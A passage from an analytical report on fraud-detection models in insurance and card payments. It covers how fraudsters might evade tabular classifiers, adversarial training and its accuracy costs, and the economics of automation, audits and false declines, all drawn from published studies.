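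A fraud count can also depend on the model it is supposed to help evaluate. Biometric Update's *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* explains that the identity verification company Socure counts a case as fraud if its own model scores it above a threshold between 0.975 and 0.99. Socure considers its figures conservative because these thresholds are so high. But the count leaves out fraudsters who manage to get a low score, so more successful evasion could look like a fall in fraud.

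National totals have the same gap. LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’* reports that British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025. The number of cases fell by 2.7% while their value rose by 14%, so whether detected fraud went up or down depends on whether it is measured by cases or by value. Dutch insurers found 9,979 frauds that year, 10% more than in 2024. Welingelichte Kringen's *Bijna 10.000 keer verzekeringsfraude ontdekt* notes that the figures alone don't show whether people committed more fraud or insurers checked more carefully.

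### Forged evidence and tuned inputs

The evidence for forgery is strong. Welingelichte Kringen describes a Dutch customer who claimed for a carpet stain that AI had added to the photograph. Scott Clayton, Zurich's UK head of fraud, describes in the company's *Insurance must prepare for a rise in deepfake AI fraud* how people find pictures of written-off cars on salvage websites, change the registration number and claim for the car. Clayton says a claims handler would accept such a picture as genuine, so the forger doesn't need to know whether the insurer uses a model.

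None of the industry figures above counts inputs tuned to a particular model. The ACFE survey covered seven kinds of AI-powered fraud, including fake documents, synthetic identities and deepfakes, but not evasion or poisoning of fraud models. The closest category was deepfake digital injection, in which a fraudster feeds fake video directly into an identity check. That can be an attack on a face recognition model, but the survey doesn't separate inputs tuned to a model from ordinary deepfakes.

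The phishing pages and the masks presented to ID.me, described earlier, are the best evidence of real attackers adapting to a model, but they come from outside claims and payments. In e-commerce, Tax and colleagues say that a blocked fraudster is likely to keep modifying an attack until it works, but they don't count such cases and say there is limited insight into how fraudsters adapt. The Sony team's altered transactions got past a live system, but researchers submitted them to test it.

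### Two explanations for the thin record

One explanation is that criminals have easier methods. Exaggerated loss was the most common type of detected fraud in Britain in 2025, with 26,900 cases, according to LBC. Someone who can add £500 to a genuine repair bill has little reason to build a substitute model. Even claimants who exploit automation may not need to know anything about machine learning. InsurTech Insights' *UK Insurance Fraud Surges as AI Tools Aid in Falsifying Claims* reports that many insurers automatically approve claims below a certain amount, and that fraudsters appear to take advantage of this.

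The other explanation is that successful attacks go unnoticed. When an insurer pays a tuned claim, it records the claim as honest. Even when a firm discovers a loss, it may not record that AI played a part. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a report in which the business insurer Allianz Commercial warns that AI's role in losses is hard to identify and that some of these losses may be recorded under categories such as cyber or crime insurance.

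Attacks could certainly go unseen. Verisk's *Unmasking Fraud* (2026) cites an industry estimate that UK insurers miss about as much fraud as they detect. But undetected fraud isn't evidence of inputs tuned to fool a model, because a slightly inflated bill can go unnoticed just as easily.

The second explanation is weaker for card payments than for insurance, because cardholders complain about most successful attacks. Banks then count those losses in their fraud totals, even if they can't tell how the thief got past the model. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, cites UK Finance's figure of £629.3 million in UK fraud losses for the first half of 2025. That total should include most successful evasions of card fraud models, although it doesn't identify them. Insurers don't receive such complaints, so they have no similar upper limit on their losses from unseen attacks.

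Insurers could look for one simple kind of tailoring in data they already have. If claimants have learned that an insurer automatically pays claims under £1,000, unusually many claims should fall just below £1,000 and unusually few just above it. Honest bills also cluster around round prices, so the insurer would need to compare these claims with those from before it introduced the limit. If it then secretly lowered the limit to £900 and the cluster moved to just below £900 a few months later, ordinary pricing would be an unlikely explanation. This test would miss claimants who adjusted the photographs or the date of the accident instead of the amount.

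## How much accuracy does protection against manipulation cost?

A firm can make the fraud model itself harder to manipulate instead of relying on a separate detector. This usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary cases. The loss in accuracy depends on which attacks the firm has to stop, and it can ignore attacks that cost the attacker more than they earn.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built an early theory on this idea by treating classification as a game. The attacker alters a case only if the gain from a successful attack exceeds the loss from making the change, and the defender trains a model to account for such changes. In one test on 481 spam messages, the spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one unit for each harmless word added. A standard filter missed 94 of the unaltered messages and all 481 of the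 altered ones. A filter designed to account for the added words missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

This result depended on each side knowing the other's costs, and it covers only one round of the game. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who doesn't know the model and has to learn about it by submitting cases. They defined the minimal adversarial cost as the least an attacker has to give up to get any case accepted. In card fraud, this includes the purchases a thief forgoes to avoid detection.

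If the model is a weighted sum of numerical features, the cheapest attack changes only the feature that lowers the score most per dollar. Suppose a thief has to lower a purchase's fraud score by 0.30. Cutting the purchase by $100 lowers the score by 0.06. Waiting a day lowers it by 0.03, but the risk that the bank cancels the card in that time costs the thief about $20. The thief could reach 0.30 by cutting the purchase by $500 or by waiting ten days at a cost of $200, so the thief waits. Combining the two would cost more than waiting alone.

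### Attacker's utility

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, applied this reasoning to modern fraud models. They define the attacker's utility as what a successful attack brings in minus what it costs to carry out:

$$u(x,x')=g(x')-c(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original record, $x'$ is the altered one, $g$ is the gain and $c$ is the cost of the changes. The attacker attacks only if the utility is at least a margin $\tau$, which is zero for an attacker willing to break even.

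Most research instead assumes the attacker has the same budget for every record. The table compares the two approaches for three purchases made with a stolen card.

| Purchase | Fixed budget | Most a thief would spend to break even | Most a thief would spend for a $100 profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $15 | $10 | $15 | $0 |
| $200 | $10 | $200 | $100 |
| $2,000 | $10 | $2,000 | $1,900 |

If a different type of card costs $20, a bank that prepares only for $10 attacks will overlook it. A profit-seeking thief will buy the card to make either of the two larger purchases.

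### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, or training a model on altered records, usually involves solving two problems at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x':\,c(x_i,x')\le\epsilon(x_i)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y_i\big)$$

The model $f$ has parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ is large when its prediction for a record is far from the true label $y_i$. The inner maximum is the worst an attacker can do to record $x_i$ within a budget of $\epsilon(x_i)$. The outer minimum looks for the parameters that make this worst case as harmless as possible. In practice, training repeats four steps:

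1. Take a batch of training records with their correct labels.
2. Change each record, within its budget, in the way that most increases the model's loss.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed records, keeping the original labels.
4. Move to the next batch and compute new changes, because the model's weak points have moved.

If the attacker has a fixed budget, $\epsilon(x_i)$ is the same for every record. Kireev and colleagues set it to $g(x_i)-\tau$ for a profit-seeking attacker, or to zero if that difference is negative.

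Step 2 has to be fast, but an accurate search for one altered payment can take thousands of runs of the model. Kireev and colleagues therefore used a version of projected gradient descent that allows impossible records during training. For example, it can change a payment's device halfway from an Android phone to an iPhone, for half the price of the full change. The allowed changes include every real change the attacker can afford, but the model also learns to resist changes that no one could make, which may reduce its accuracy.

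### Why resistance lowers accuracy

A feature the attacker can change may still help the model detect fraud. Suppose half the payments in a test are fraudulent, and 60% of the fraudulent payments but only 20% of the honest ones come from a certain type of device. A model that flags every payment from this type of device is right 70% of the time. If every fraudster switches to another type, the model catches no fraud and is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

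Adversarial training assumes that everyone who can afford the change makes it. If switching costs ten cents, the trained model will not use the device as a signal, and its accuracy will fall to 50% even if no thief switches. In this example, the signal is worth using as long as fewer than two-thirds of the thieves who have the device switch. A bank rarely knows that share, and it may rise once thieves learn which signals the model uses.

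### The experiments of Kireev and colleagues

Kireev and colleagues used three datasets. TwitterBot has about 3,400 accounts, some run by bots, and HomeCredit has about 300,000 loan applications. The third, IEEE-CIS, is the set of online payments also used in FraudBench. They estimated a price for each change an attacker could make, using darknet markets where they could.

On the IEEE-CIS dataset, the thief could change three features: the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20. The thief's gain was the amount of the payment.

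On HomeCredit, the applicant could change 28 of the 33 features and stood to gain the full amount of the loan. Changing the hour of the application cost $0.10, a new phone number $10, temporary ownership of a car $100 and a fake diploma $1,000. Each extra dollar of stated income cost a dollar. An applicant could also pay someone with excellent credit to share an account. The researchers assumed that this cost $10,000 and closed half the gap between the applicant's credit score and the maximum. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore cost as much as raising it from 0.75 to 0.875.

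At each step, the attack made the change that lowered the model's score most per dollar. When it succeeded against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on the IEEE-CIS dataset, it cost on average only 3% more than the cheapest possible attack.

The average successful attack on IEEE-CIS earned between about $10 and $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the most profitable target, and the attack could get nearly all the test records past it. An attacker with a $10 budget succeeded 45% of the time, averaged over TabNet, XGBoost and a logistic regression. That budget doesn't cover a new card, so these attacks changed only the device and the email domain, at a cost of at most $0.30.

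The simplest defence is to remove every feature the attacker can change. The resulting model is immune to these attacks, but it is less accurate:

| Dataset | Undefended accuracy | Accuracy without changeable features | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HomeCredit | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| TwitterBot | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |

Any other defence is worth using only if it resists attacks better than the undefended model and is more accurate than the model without changeable features. On TwitterBot, removing those features barely reduces accuracy, so Kireev and colleagues didn't test adversarial training there. On HomeCredit, removing them eliminates about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

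Judging by the guessing scores, half the test cases in the two larger datasets were probably frauds or defaults. If a model makes errors equally often on both halves, a drop from 0.755 to 0.685 raises its false positive rate from 24.5% to 31.5%, which means 700 more false alarms per 10,000 honest payments. A real bank would choose a threshold that flags far fewer honest customers, so it can't use these figures directly to estimate its own increase in false alarms.

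### Training against the wrong attacker

Fixed-budget training protected against a fixed-budget attacker as long as the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. An attacker with $1,000 made large profits against a model trained for a $10 budget.

On IEEE-CIS, training for a larger attack budget of $30 cut accuracy so much that removing the changeable features became the better choice. An attacker with $30 can change all three features at once, so the trained model can't safely rely on any of them and has little chance of beating a model trained without them.

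Fixed-budget training was less useful against attackers who spend more when the prize is larger. It helped on IEEE-CIS but did little on HomeCredit, and one model trained for a $4,000 budget let attackers earn more than the undefended model did. A likely reason is that this training makes the model rely less on fields that are cheap to change, such as phone numbers, and more on expensive ones, such as credit scores. Changing a credit score by sharing an account costs $10,000, which is too much for an applicant with $4,000 but easily affordable for someone seeking a $500,000 loan.

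Training against a profit-seeking attacker worked better. On IEEE-CIS, attackers succeeded only if they would accept a smaller profit than the defender had assumed in training. On HomeCredit, training with a margin of $1 million cut the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy. With a margin that large, the training alters only the largest applications, so the model can still use changeable features for most applicants.

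Profit-based training also made both models more resistant to fixed-budget attackers, although fixed-budget training worked better when the budget was small. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend profit-based training when the defender doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect.

### How realistic are the prices and gains?

Kireev and colleagues treat the changeable features as independent and add up the prices of changing them. In a real loan application, one forged letter from an employer might change the job, the type of income and the length of employment together, so the true cost could be much lower than the sum. But changing only the job may contradict the stated income, and the assumed price leaves out the risk that a reviewer notices.

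Prices also differ between attackers. A thief who already holds 500 stolen cards of different types pays almost nothing to switch from one type to another. Some of the HomeCredit prices are only illustrations. An applicant can report a higher income for free if the lender never asks for proof.

A defender can allow for this by assuming the lowest plausible price for each change, since a model that resists an attack at a low price also resists it at a higher one. But assuming low prices can reduce accuracy. If the bank assumes that a new card costs $1 instead of $20, even a small attack budget covers it, and the model has to stop relying on card type.

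The main experiments also assume that the attacker can't change the gain. In a further test on IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the payment amount. Both kinds of training still made the model harder to attack than the undefended one, but strengthening the profit-based training no longer reliably improved protection, probably because it still assumed a fixed gain.

Even this test was mild, because the thief paid a dollar for each dollar added to the payment. Raising the amount could help the payment pass but never increase the thief's profit. In practice, a thief with a stolen card can usually raise the amount at no cost, up to the card's limit.

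The comparison of baselines leaves out the accuracy lost by switching models. This form of adversarial training needs a model with gradients, such as TabNet, which had an accuracy of 0.77 on IEEE-CIS before any defence, compared with 0.83 for XGBoost. A bank that replaced XGBoost with TabNet to use this defence would lose about six percentage points before adversarial training began. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) extends robust training to tree models. It warns that in some applications even a small drop in accuracy would cost more than the attacks it prevents.

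### Has the trade-off narrowed?

Newer results show that some models can become much more resistant to manipulation while losing little accuracy, but other models get worse in every respect. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, found adversarial training in 18 studies, more than any other defence, and identifies the trade-off between resistance and ordinary accuracy as the method's main limitation. In FraudBench, adversarial training was the best of three defences on the datasets with realistic rules.

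*TabularBench* gives the clearest evidence of how much accuracy lending models lose when they are protected against manipulation. It tested five neural networks on Lending Club loans, using an attack that keeps each application valid and doesn't change the 19 features the lender controls. Each cell in the table gives the figure for ordinary training, then for adversarial training. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

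| Network | Defaults caught, no attack | Defaults caught, under attack | Good borrowers rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 37% → 39% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 36% → 6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 35% → 0% |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 38% → 45% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 36% → 35% |

Adversarial training worked best on RLN, which went from catching no defaults under attack to catching 63%, and rejected only about two more good borrowers in every hundred. TabTransformer seems to improve both with and without an attack, but partly by rejecting more people. Adversarial training made STG and TabNet approve nearly everyone. STG with ordinary training resisted the attack almost as well as RLN did after adversarial training, so a lender could gain as much from its choice of network as from adversarial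 training.

A poor model can also score well under attack, because rejecting every application would catch 100% of defaults. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* cites a score of 81.5% under attack for an adversarially trained STG. Only one adversarially trained version of STG in TabularBench catches that many defaults even without an attack. That version, trained with added synthetic loans, rejects about 58% of good borrowers.

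*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests large networks already trained on many artificial tables. The user gives them labelled example records along with each new case, and they need no further training. On Lending Club loans, an attack cut the share of defaults caught from about 60% to 9% for TabPFNv2 and 10% for TabICL. Replacing the example records with altered ones raised the share caught under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. A lender could try this defence without retraining, because it doesn't change the network's parameters, but the share caught is still well below that of the best adversarially trained networks.

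The evidence on tree models is mixed. The same attack cut the share of defaults caught from about two-thirds to 10.3% for XGBoost and 27.5% for a random forest. Even 27.5% overstates the forest's robustness, because the loans tuned to fool RLN, described earlier, harmed it more.

Tree-based models did far better in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of software that detects intruders on computer networks. An exact search for successful attacks, limited to features an intruder could control, confirmed that a random forest and XGBoost were both robust. One neural network's detection rate fell to 22% at the larger of two attack budgets. The tree-based models needed no special training to be robust, so they lost no accuracy. The difference from Lending Club probably comes more from the features than from the trees, since intruders may control fewer of the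 features that reveal them than borrowers do.

A firm may therefore get more from dealing with the few features that attackers can easily change than from retraining the whole model. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) studied detectors of fraudulent websites with a ROC AUC between 0.979 and 0.995. Successful attacks mostly changed a small number of influential features that were easy to alter. Removing some of these did little good if the detector still used the status of the site's security certificate, which was also easy to alter. Making features harder to alter helped only when it completely blocked the easiest changes, and even then the attack could still get every site past a logistic regression model.

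Removing an easily manipulated feature from a model prevents people from exploiting it, but the model then loses the information in that feature. A lender that instead starts checking stated income against tax records also prevents this manipulation and can keep using income in the model.

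## When do the benefits of using the model outweigh the risk of attack?

A firm without a model still loses money to fraud. Fraudsters deceive staff too, and they can learn a fixed rule, such as paying every claim under €500 without review, by trying it a few times. So attack losses count against a model only where they exceed what the firm would lose with its best alternative. That alternative might be staff review, fixed rules, or a mixed system that automates some cases and sends the rest to people.

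To compare these options, a firm needs to know what each costs to run and maintain, how fast it pays, how much ordinary fraud it catches, how much it loses to attackers, and how often it delays or refuses honest customers.

### A worked example

A hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, and each costs €60 for staff to handle. A model could handle 70,000 of them for €5 each. Running, retraining and testing the model would cost a fixed €1.0 million a year. Without any attacks, the insurer would save €2.85 million a year (70,000 × €55 − €1.0 million).

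Suppose attackers submit false claims for €2,500 each, designed to qualify for automatic payment. Staff would stop 50% of them and the model stops only 10%. Each attempt then costs the insurer €2,250 on average with the model and €1,250 with staff, a difference of €1,000. The model therefore pays for itself as long as there are fewer than 2,850 attempts a year, or about 4% of the automated claims. In general,

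$$\text{break-even attempts}=\frac{Ns-K}{(q_s-q_m)L}$$

where $N$ is the number of automated claims, $s$ the handling cost saved on each, $K$ the fixed cost, $L$ the size of a false claim, and $q_s$ and $q_m$ the shares of attacks that staff and the model stop. This assumes that staff and the model catch the same amount of ordinary fraud. The table changes that assumption and several others.

| Change to the example | Saving before attacks | Extra loss per attempt | Break-even attempts |
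|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | €2.85m | €1,000 | 2,850 |
| Staff handle a claim for €40 | €1.45m | €1,000 | 1,450 |
| Fixed costs are €2.0m | €1.85m | €1,000 | 1,850 |
| Model misses 200 more ordinary frauds of €2,500 | €2.35m | €1,000 | 2,350 |
| Staff stop 20% of attacks | €2.85m | €250 | 11,400 |
| Staff stop 70% of attacks | €2.85m | €1,500 | 1,900 |
| Attackers claim €5,000 | €2.85m | €2,000 | 1,425 |
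| €40 handling, €2.0m fixed costs, 70% stopped by staff, €5,000 claims | €0.45m | €3,000 | 150 |

No single change makes the model look like a bad choice, but four unfavourable changes together cut the break-even point from 2,850 attempts to 150. Of the inputs, firms probably know least about the share of attacks that staff stop. If staff did no better than the loan reviewers described earlier, who cited real evidence of forgery in only about one judgement in ten, using the model would add almost nothing to losses from attacks.

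The insurer could also automate only claims below €1,000. If 50,000 of the 70,000 claims are that small, it would save €1.75 million a year. An attacker who submits a claim for just under €1,000 to the model gets about €900 on average, while one who submits a €2,500 claim to staff gets €1,250. Attackers with a limited number of policies would therefore gain more by submitting larger claims to staff, and the insurer would lose no more to them than it does without a model.

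Full automation saves €1.1 million more than this mixed system but loses €1,000 more per attempt, so it is the better choice only below 1,100 attempts. An insurer that compared the model only with staff would set the limit far too high, at 2,850. The mixed system's advantage would shrink if easy small payments attracted people who would not have tried to deceive a claims handler.

### Published costs and savings

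Published estimates suggest that a gap of €55 per case is realistic, at least for office work on documents. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) estimates that an underwriter needs two hours to assess a business insurance application, or 30 minutes with AI. That saves $60 to $75 in labour per case, while the AI costs $0.55, including a second model that criticises the first one's work. The estimate leaves out queues, exceptions and rework.

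*Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) assumes that an auditor on $85 an hour takes 15 minutes to check a document, which costs about $21, while software does it for $0.03 to $0.05. The reported saving of more than 94% is less certain, because the calculation includes the cost of three auditors for every document. Neither estimate includes losses to attackers.

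The best evidence comparing realistic alternatives comes from public benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in a US food aid programme, where states with a payment error rate of 6% or more face penalties. In two states, having staff review the riskiest cases cost about 2 to 11 times as much as reaching the same target with staff and AI combined. In Massachusetts, AI alone couldn't detect enough errors to reach the target. The researchers chose the best scope of review for each budget with hindsight, so a real programme would probably save less. Payment errors also don't adapt to reviews, whereas attackers do.

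Results from a pilot may not last either. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to select housing benefit claims for review. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) says that in the pilot, two-thirds of high-risk cases involved the wrong amount of benefit. The Guardian reported from official figures that over three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate. Officials spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved nothing and affected more than 200,000 people, or roughly £22 per person, not counting the claimants' time and worry.

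### When a detector pays for itself

Amerirad and colleagues propose that insurers treat a defence as cost-efficient if it costs less than the frequency of attacks multiplied by their severity. If the insurer in the example faces 500 attempts a year, the model approves 450 of them and the insurer loses €1.125 million. A defence costing €1 million would therefore count as cost-efficient under this rule, but it would save only €112,500 if it stopped a tenth of the false payments.

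The rule leaves out the share of the loss that the defence prevents, and attackers can reduce that share by adapting. A better condition is

$$D+R<e\,A\,(1-q_m)\,L$$

where $D$ is the cost of the defence, $R$ the cost of its false alarms, $A$ the number of attempts, and $e$ the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stops after attackers have responded.

Suppose an attack detector costs €300,000 a year and wrongly flags 2% of the 70,000 automated claims. Staff check these 1,400 claims at €60 each, so the total cost is €384,000. If the detector stops half of the attacks the model would have paid, it saves €1,125 per attempt and breaks even at 342 attempts a year. If attackers adapt and it stops only a tenth, it saves €225 per attempt and breaks even at 1,707. With 500 attempts a year, the insurer gains €178,500 if the detector stops half of these attacks and loses €271,500 if it stops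 a tenth.

The detector may stop fewer than half of attacks even before attackers adapt. If staff recognise only half of the attacks they see, it would have to flag every attack to stop half, unless its alerts also show staff what to look for.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) cites an older result by Gordon and Loeb that limits security spending to 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. At 500 attempts, that limit would be about €414,000, so the detector would also pass this test and still lose money after attackers adapted. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the threat does not respond to the defence. When Bono adds an attacker who adapts, the best level of spending rises, because adaptation reduces the protection the defender has bought.

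The insurer could instead switch to a robust model, which is harder to manipulate but less accurate. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when this is worthwhile. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is wrong no more often on attacks than on other cases. If all errors cost the same, switching is worthwhile as long as the loss in accuracy is no greater than the ordinary model's accuracy times the share of cases that are attacks. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

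At 100 attacks per million cases, a defended model is worth using only if the defense lowers its accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) did a similar calculation for a well-known image model in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* and found that the undefended version was better unless more than about 17% of the images were attacks.

These thresholds fall sharply if errors on attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If they cost ten times as much, the robust model in the first calculation could be worth using at accuracies as low as 86.3%. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. They still advise most companies to try cheaper measures first, such as requiring a verified account, adding hand-written rules, and retraining often enough that an attack stops working.

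### The attacker's profit

An attacker's costs determine how many attempts the insurer will face. Suppose an attacker spends a fixed sum $F$ on developing a method, then uses it on $n$ claims. Each claim costs $c$ to submit and brings in $G$ with probability $p$, so the expected profit is

$$n(pG-c)-F$$

Samsinger and colleagues use a model of the same form, with an additional penalty for failed attempts.

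In the example, $p$ is 0.9 and $G$ is €2,500. If the policy and supporting evidence for each claim cost €300, the attacker makes €1,950 per attempt on average. At that rate, the attacker recovers a development cost of €20,000 by the eleventh claim and has made a profit of €370,000 after 200 claims.

If a detector halves the attacker's success rate, the attacker breaks even later, at the twenty-fifth claim, but still earns €145,000 from 200 claims. If the insurer instead recognises the method and blocks it after ten claims, the attacker loses €500, even though nine of the ten claims succeed on average. Limiting how many times a method can be used can therefore deter an attacker more than making each attempt less likely to succeed.

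*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a defender invests first and the attacker responds. In one numerical example, letting the defender invest in faster repair as well as prevention cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10 (the units are arbitrary). Faster repair also reduced the attacker's incentive to invest.

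Blocking a method at one insurer may not be enough, because the attacker can use it at several. Ten claims at each of five insurers would earn the attacker €77,500 after the fixed cost. Insurers could prevent this by quickly sharing the signs of a new attack, but Bono argues that firms tend to invest too little in such sharing because much of the benefit goes to others.

### Why correlated losses matter more than the average

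Claims handlers differ, so a false claim that deceives one may fail with the next. A model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same features, so a method that works once will probably keep working until the insurer changes the system. The losses are therefore correlated, because many claims that use the same method succeed or fail together.

The average loss does not show this risk. Suppose one insurer faces 1,000 attempts every year, while another faces none in nine years out of ten and 10,000 in the tenth, when someone sells a working method online. If each attempt adds €1,000 in losses, both lose an average of €1 million a year to attacks and keep €1.85 million of the model's savings. But the second insurer is €7.15 million worse off in its bad year than if it had used only staff, which could be a serious problem for a small company.

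Caps limit these losses even when nobody has recognised the attack. The insurer can cap each automatic payment, the total paid to any garage or bank account, and the total paid automatically in a week. In the bad year, about 192 false claims arrive each week. If the insurer noticed unusually high payments and sent all claims to staff after four weeks, the model would have handled about 770 false claims, and the extra loss would be about €0.77 million instead of €10 million.

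A pause like this costs about €74,000 a week in lost savings. It also requires staff who can take on 1,350 more claims a week at short notice, so an insurer that dismissed most of its claims handlers after automating could not use it. An attacker who knows the weekly cap can stay below it, but would then have to steal more slowly.

### Optimal auditing and random review

Economists studied the choice of which claims to investigate long before insurers used machine learning. An insurer can't afford to investigate every claim, and if it investigates none, more people will cheat. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, worked out the cheapest policy for an insurer that sees warning signs, or red flags, on each claim:

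1. For every combination of flags, estimate how much more common it is among fraudulent claims than among honest ones.
2. Rank the combinations by this ratio.
3. Investigate every claim above a certain ratio and pay the rest.

They applied this to car insurance data from a large European company that received about 500,000 claims in the period studied. The average claim was €1,284, an investigation cost €280, and about 8% of claims were fraudulent. The best policy investigated 9.23% of claims, including 67% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the honest ones. It saved €21 million, or 41% of the cost of fraud.

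Dionne and colleagues used an insurer that investigates no claims as the baseline, so an insurer that already investigates some would save less. They also assumed that an investigation always reveals the truth, and suspected fraud was counted as fraud in their data.

At the cut-off, the chance of fraud was about 22%, so the expected saving on a €1,284 claim roughly equalled the €280 cost of investigating it. This calculation ignored deterrence. Dionne and colleagues show that, with deterrence included, an insurer may do better to investigate some claims at a loss. At a 15% chance of fraud, for example, each investigation loses about €87 on average. A hundred of them lose about €8,700, which is worthwhile if they deter at least seven false claims.

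Such a policy is hard to maintain because the better it deters fraud, the less fraud investigators find. Dionne and colleagues therefore advise against running the investigation unit as a profit centre, since a manager who judged it by the money it recovered would stop the investigations that deter fraud.

Red flags deter fraud partly because policyholders can't tell which combination will trigger an investigation, so the decision looks random to them. Someone who can probe the model may learn which combinations avoid an investigation. Dionne and colleagues found that using red flags to choose which claims to investigate still works if fraudsters can hide some flags, as long as the flags remain informative, but a carefully tuned claim might show no flags at all.

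Random review doesn't have this weakness, because nothing in a claim affects its chance of selection. In the worked example, reviewing 5% of the automated claims would mean 3,500 reviews a year at €60 each, for a total of €210,000. A single false claim has a 90% chance of passing the model, a 5% chance of selection after that, and a 50% chance that the reviewer recognises it, so random review would catch it only 2.25% of the time. But if someone submits 100 such claims, reviewers have a 90% chance of catching at least one. If the insurer then searches for similar claims, it may discover the whole method.

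An opportunist is harder to deter with such a low rate. Someone who would gain €500 by exaggerating a claim, but lose €5,000 if caught, would need to face a detection chance of more than 9.1% before honesty made more financial sense. Many people will be honest at much lower rates because cheating bothers them, and Dionne and colleagues include this reluctance in their model as a moral cost.

### Costs to honest customers

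A firm that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm of false alarms. Business Day's *How false declines on cards cost SA banks R2.6m a year* (2026) describes a calculation by BPC, which sells payment technology, for a hypothetical bank that wrongly declines 50,000 payments of $30 every month, or $18 million a year. The bank would lose only about $42,000 a year in interchange, the fee it receives on each card payment, if it were in Europe, and about $160,000 if it were in South Africa, where fees are higher. Shops and customers bear most of the remaining cost, though the bank may also lose customers.

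A bank can profit from refusing many honest payments to stop one fraudulent one. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) assumes that half of wrongly declined purchases never go through on the same card and that the bank loses a 1.75% fee on those. Declining an honest €100 purchase then costs the bank about €0.88 on average. If liability rules made the bank cover the full cost of fraud, it could refuse 114 honest purchases to stop one fraudulent purchase of the same size without losing money.

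Estimates of the total harm are rough. The same paper cites a 2015 report that put wrongly blocked US sales at $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of card fraud, but a blocked sale isn't lost if the customer pays another way. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* says that fraud-related false declines affected about one in 15 consumers in 2017. PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* (2026) gives a figure of 15%, but that covers payments declined for any reason within 30 days, including insufficient funds (27% of the declines), so the two figures aren't comparable.

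An insurer can include this harm by putting a price on it. If a wrongly delayed claim costs the customer €100 in time and inconvenience, the 1,400 false alarms in the example add €140,000 in costs, and the number of attempts needed for the detector to pay for itself rises from 342 to 466. However, a single price doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A model could flag the same honest customer repeatedly without changing the average cost per claim.

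### Cheaper AI for both sides

Falling AI costs help the attacker more than the insurer. If automated handling in the example fell from €5 to €1 a claim, the insurer would save another €280,000 a year, about a tenth of what it already saves. Bono considers the fixed cost of adopting AI for attacks to be close to zero today. If the attack method cost €200 to develop instead of €20,000, it would pay for itself with the first claim instead of the eleventh, and would still be profitable if the insurer blocked it after ten claims.

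Detection is also a weaker deterrent when attempts are cheaper. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) shows that an attack with no fixed cost is profitable unless the chance of stopping it is at least $1-c/G$, where $c$ is the cost of an attempt and $G$ is the gain if it succeeds. For a gain of €2,500, that minimum is 88% when an attempt costs €300 and 98.8% when it costs €30. An insurer can raise the attacker's costs in ways that AI doesn't affect, such as requiring a policy to run for several months before it pays claims automatically.

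The insurer gains most if AI also makes investigations cheaper. If AI cut the cost of a review from €60 to €15, in line with the fourfold time saving in the underwriting study, the insurer could review 20% of automated claims at random for the same €210,000. Reviewers would then catch a reused method after about 11 attempts on average instead of 44.

Cheaper AI may also lead firms to automate more. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which a firm should buy no dedicated defence when the potential loss and the AI's capability are small. Once a defence is worthwhile, the right amount to spend grows in proportion to how widely the firm uses the AI. A plan that doubles automation but leaves the security budget unchanged would therefore overstate the savings.

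### Deciding how much to automate

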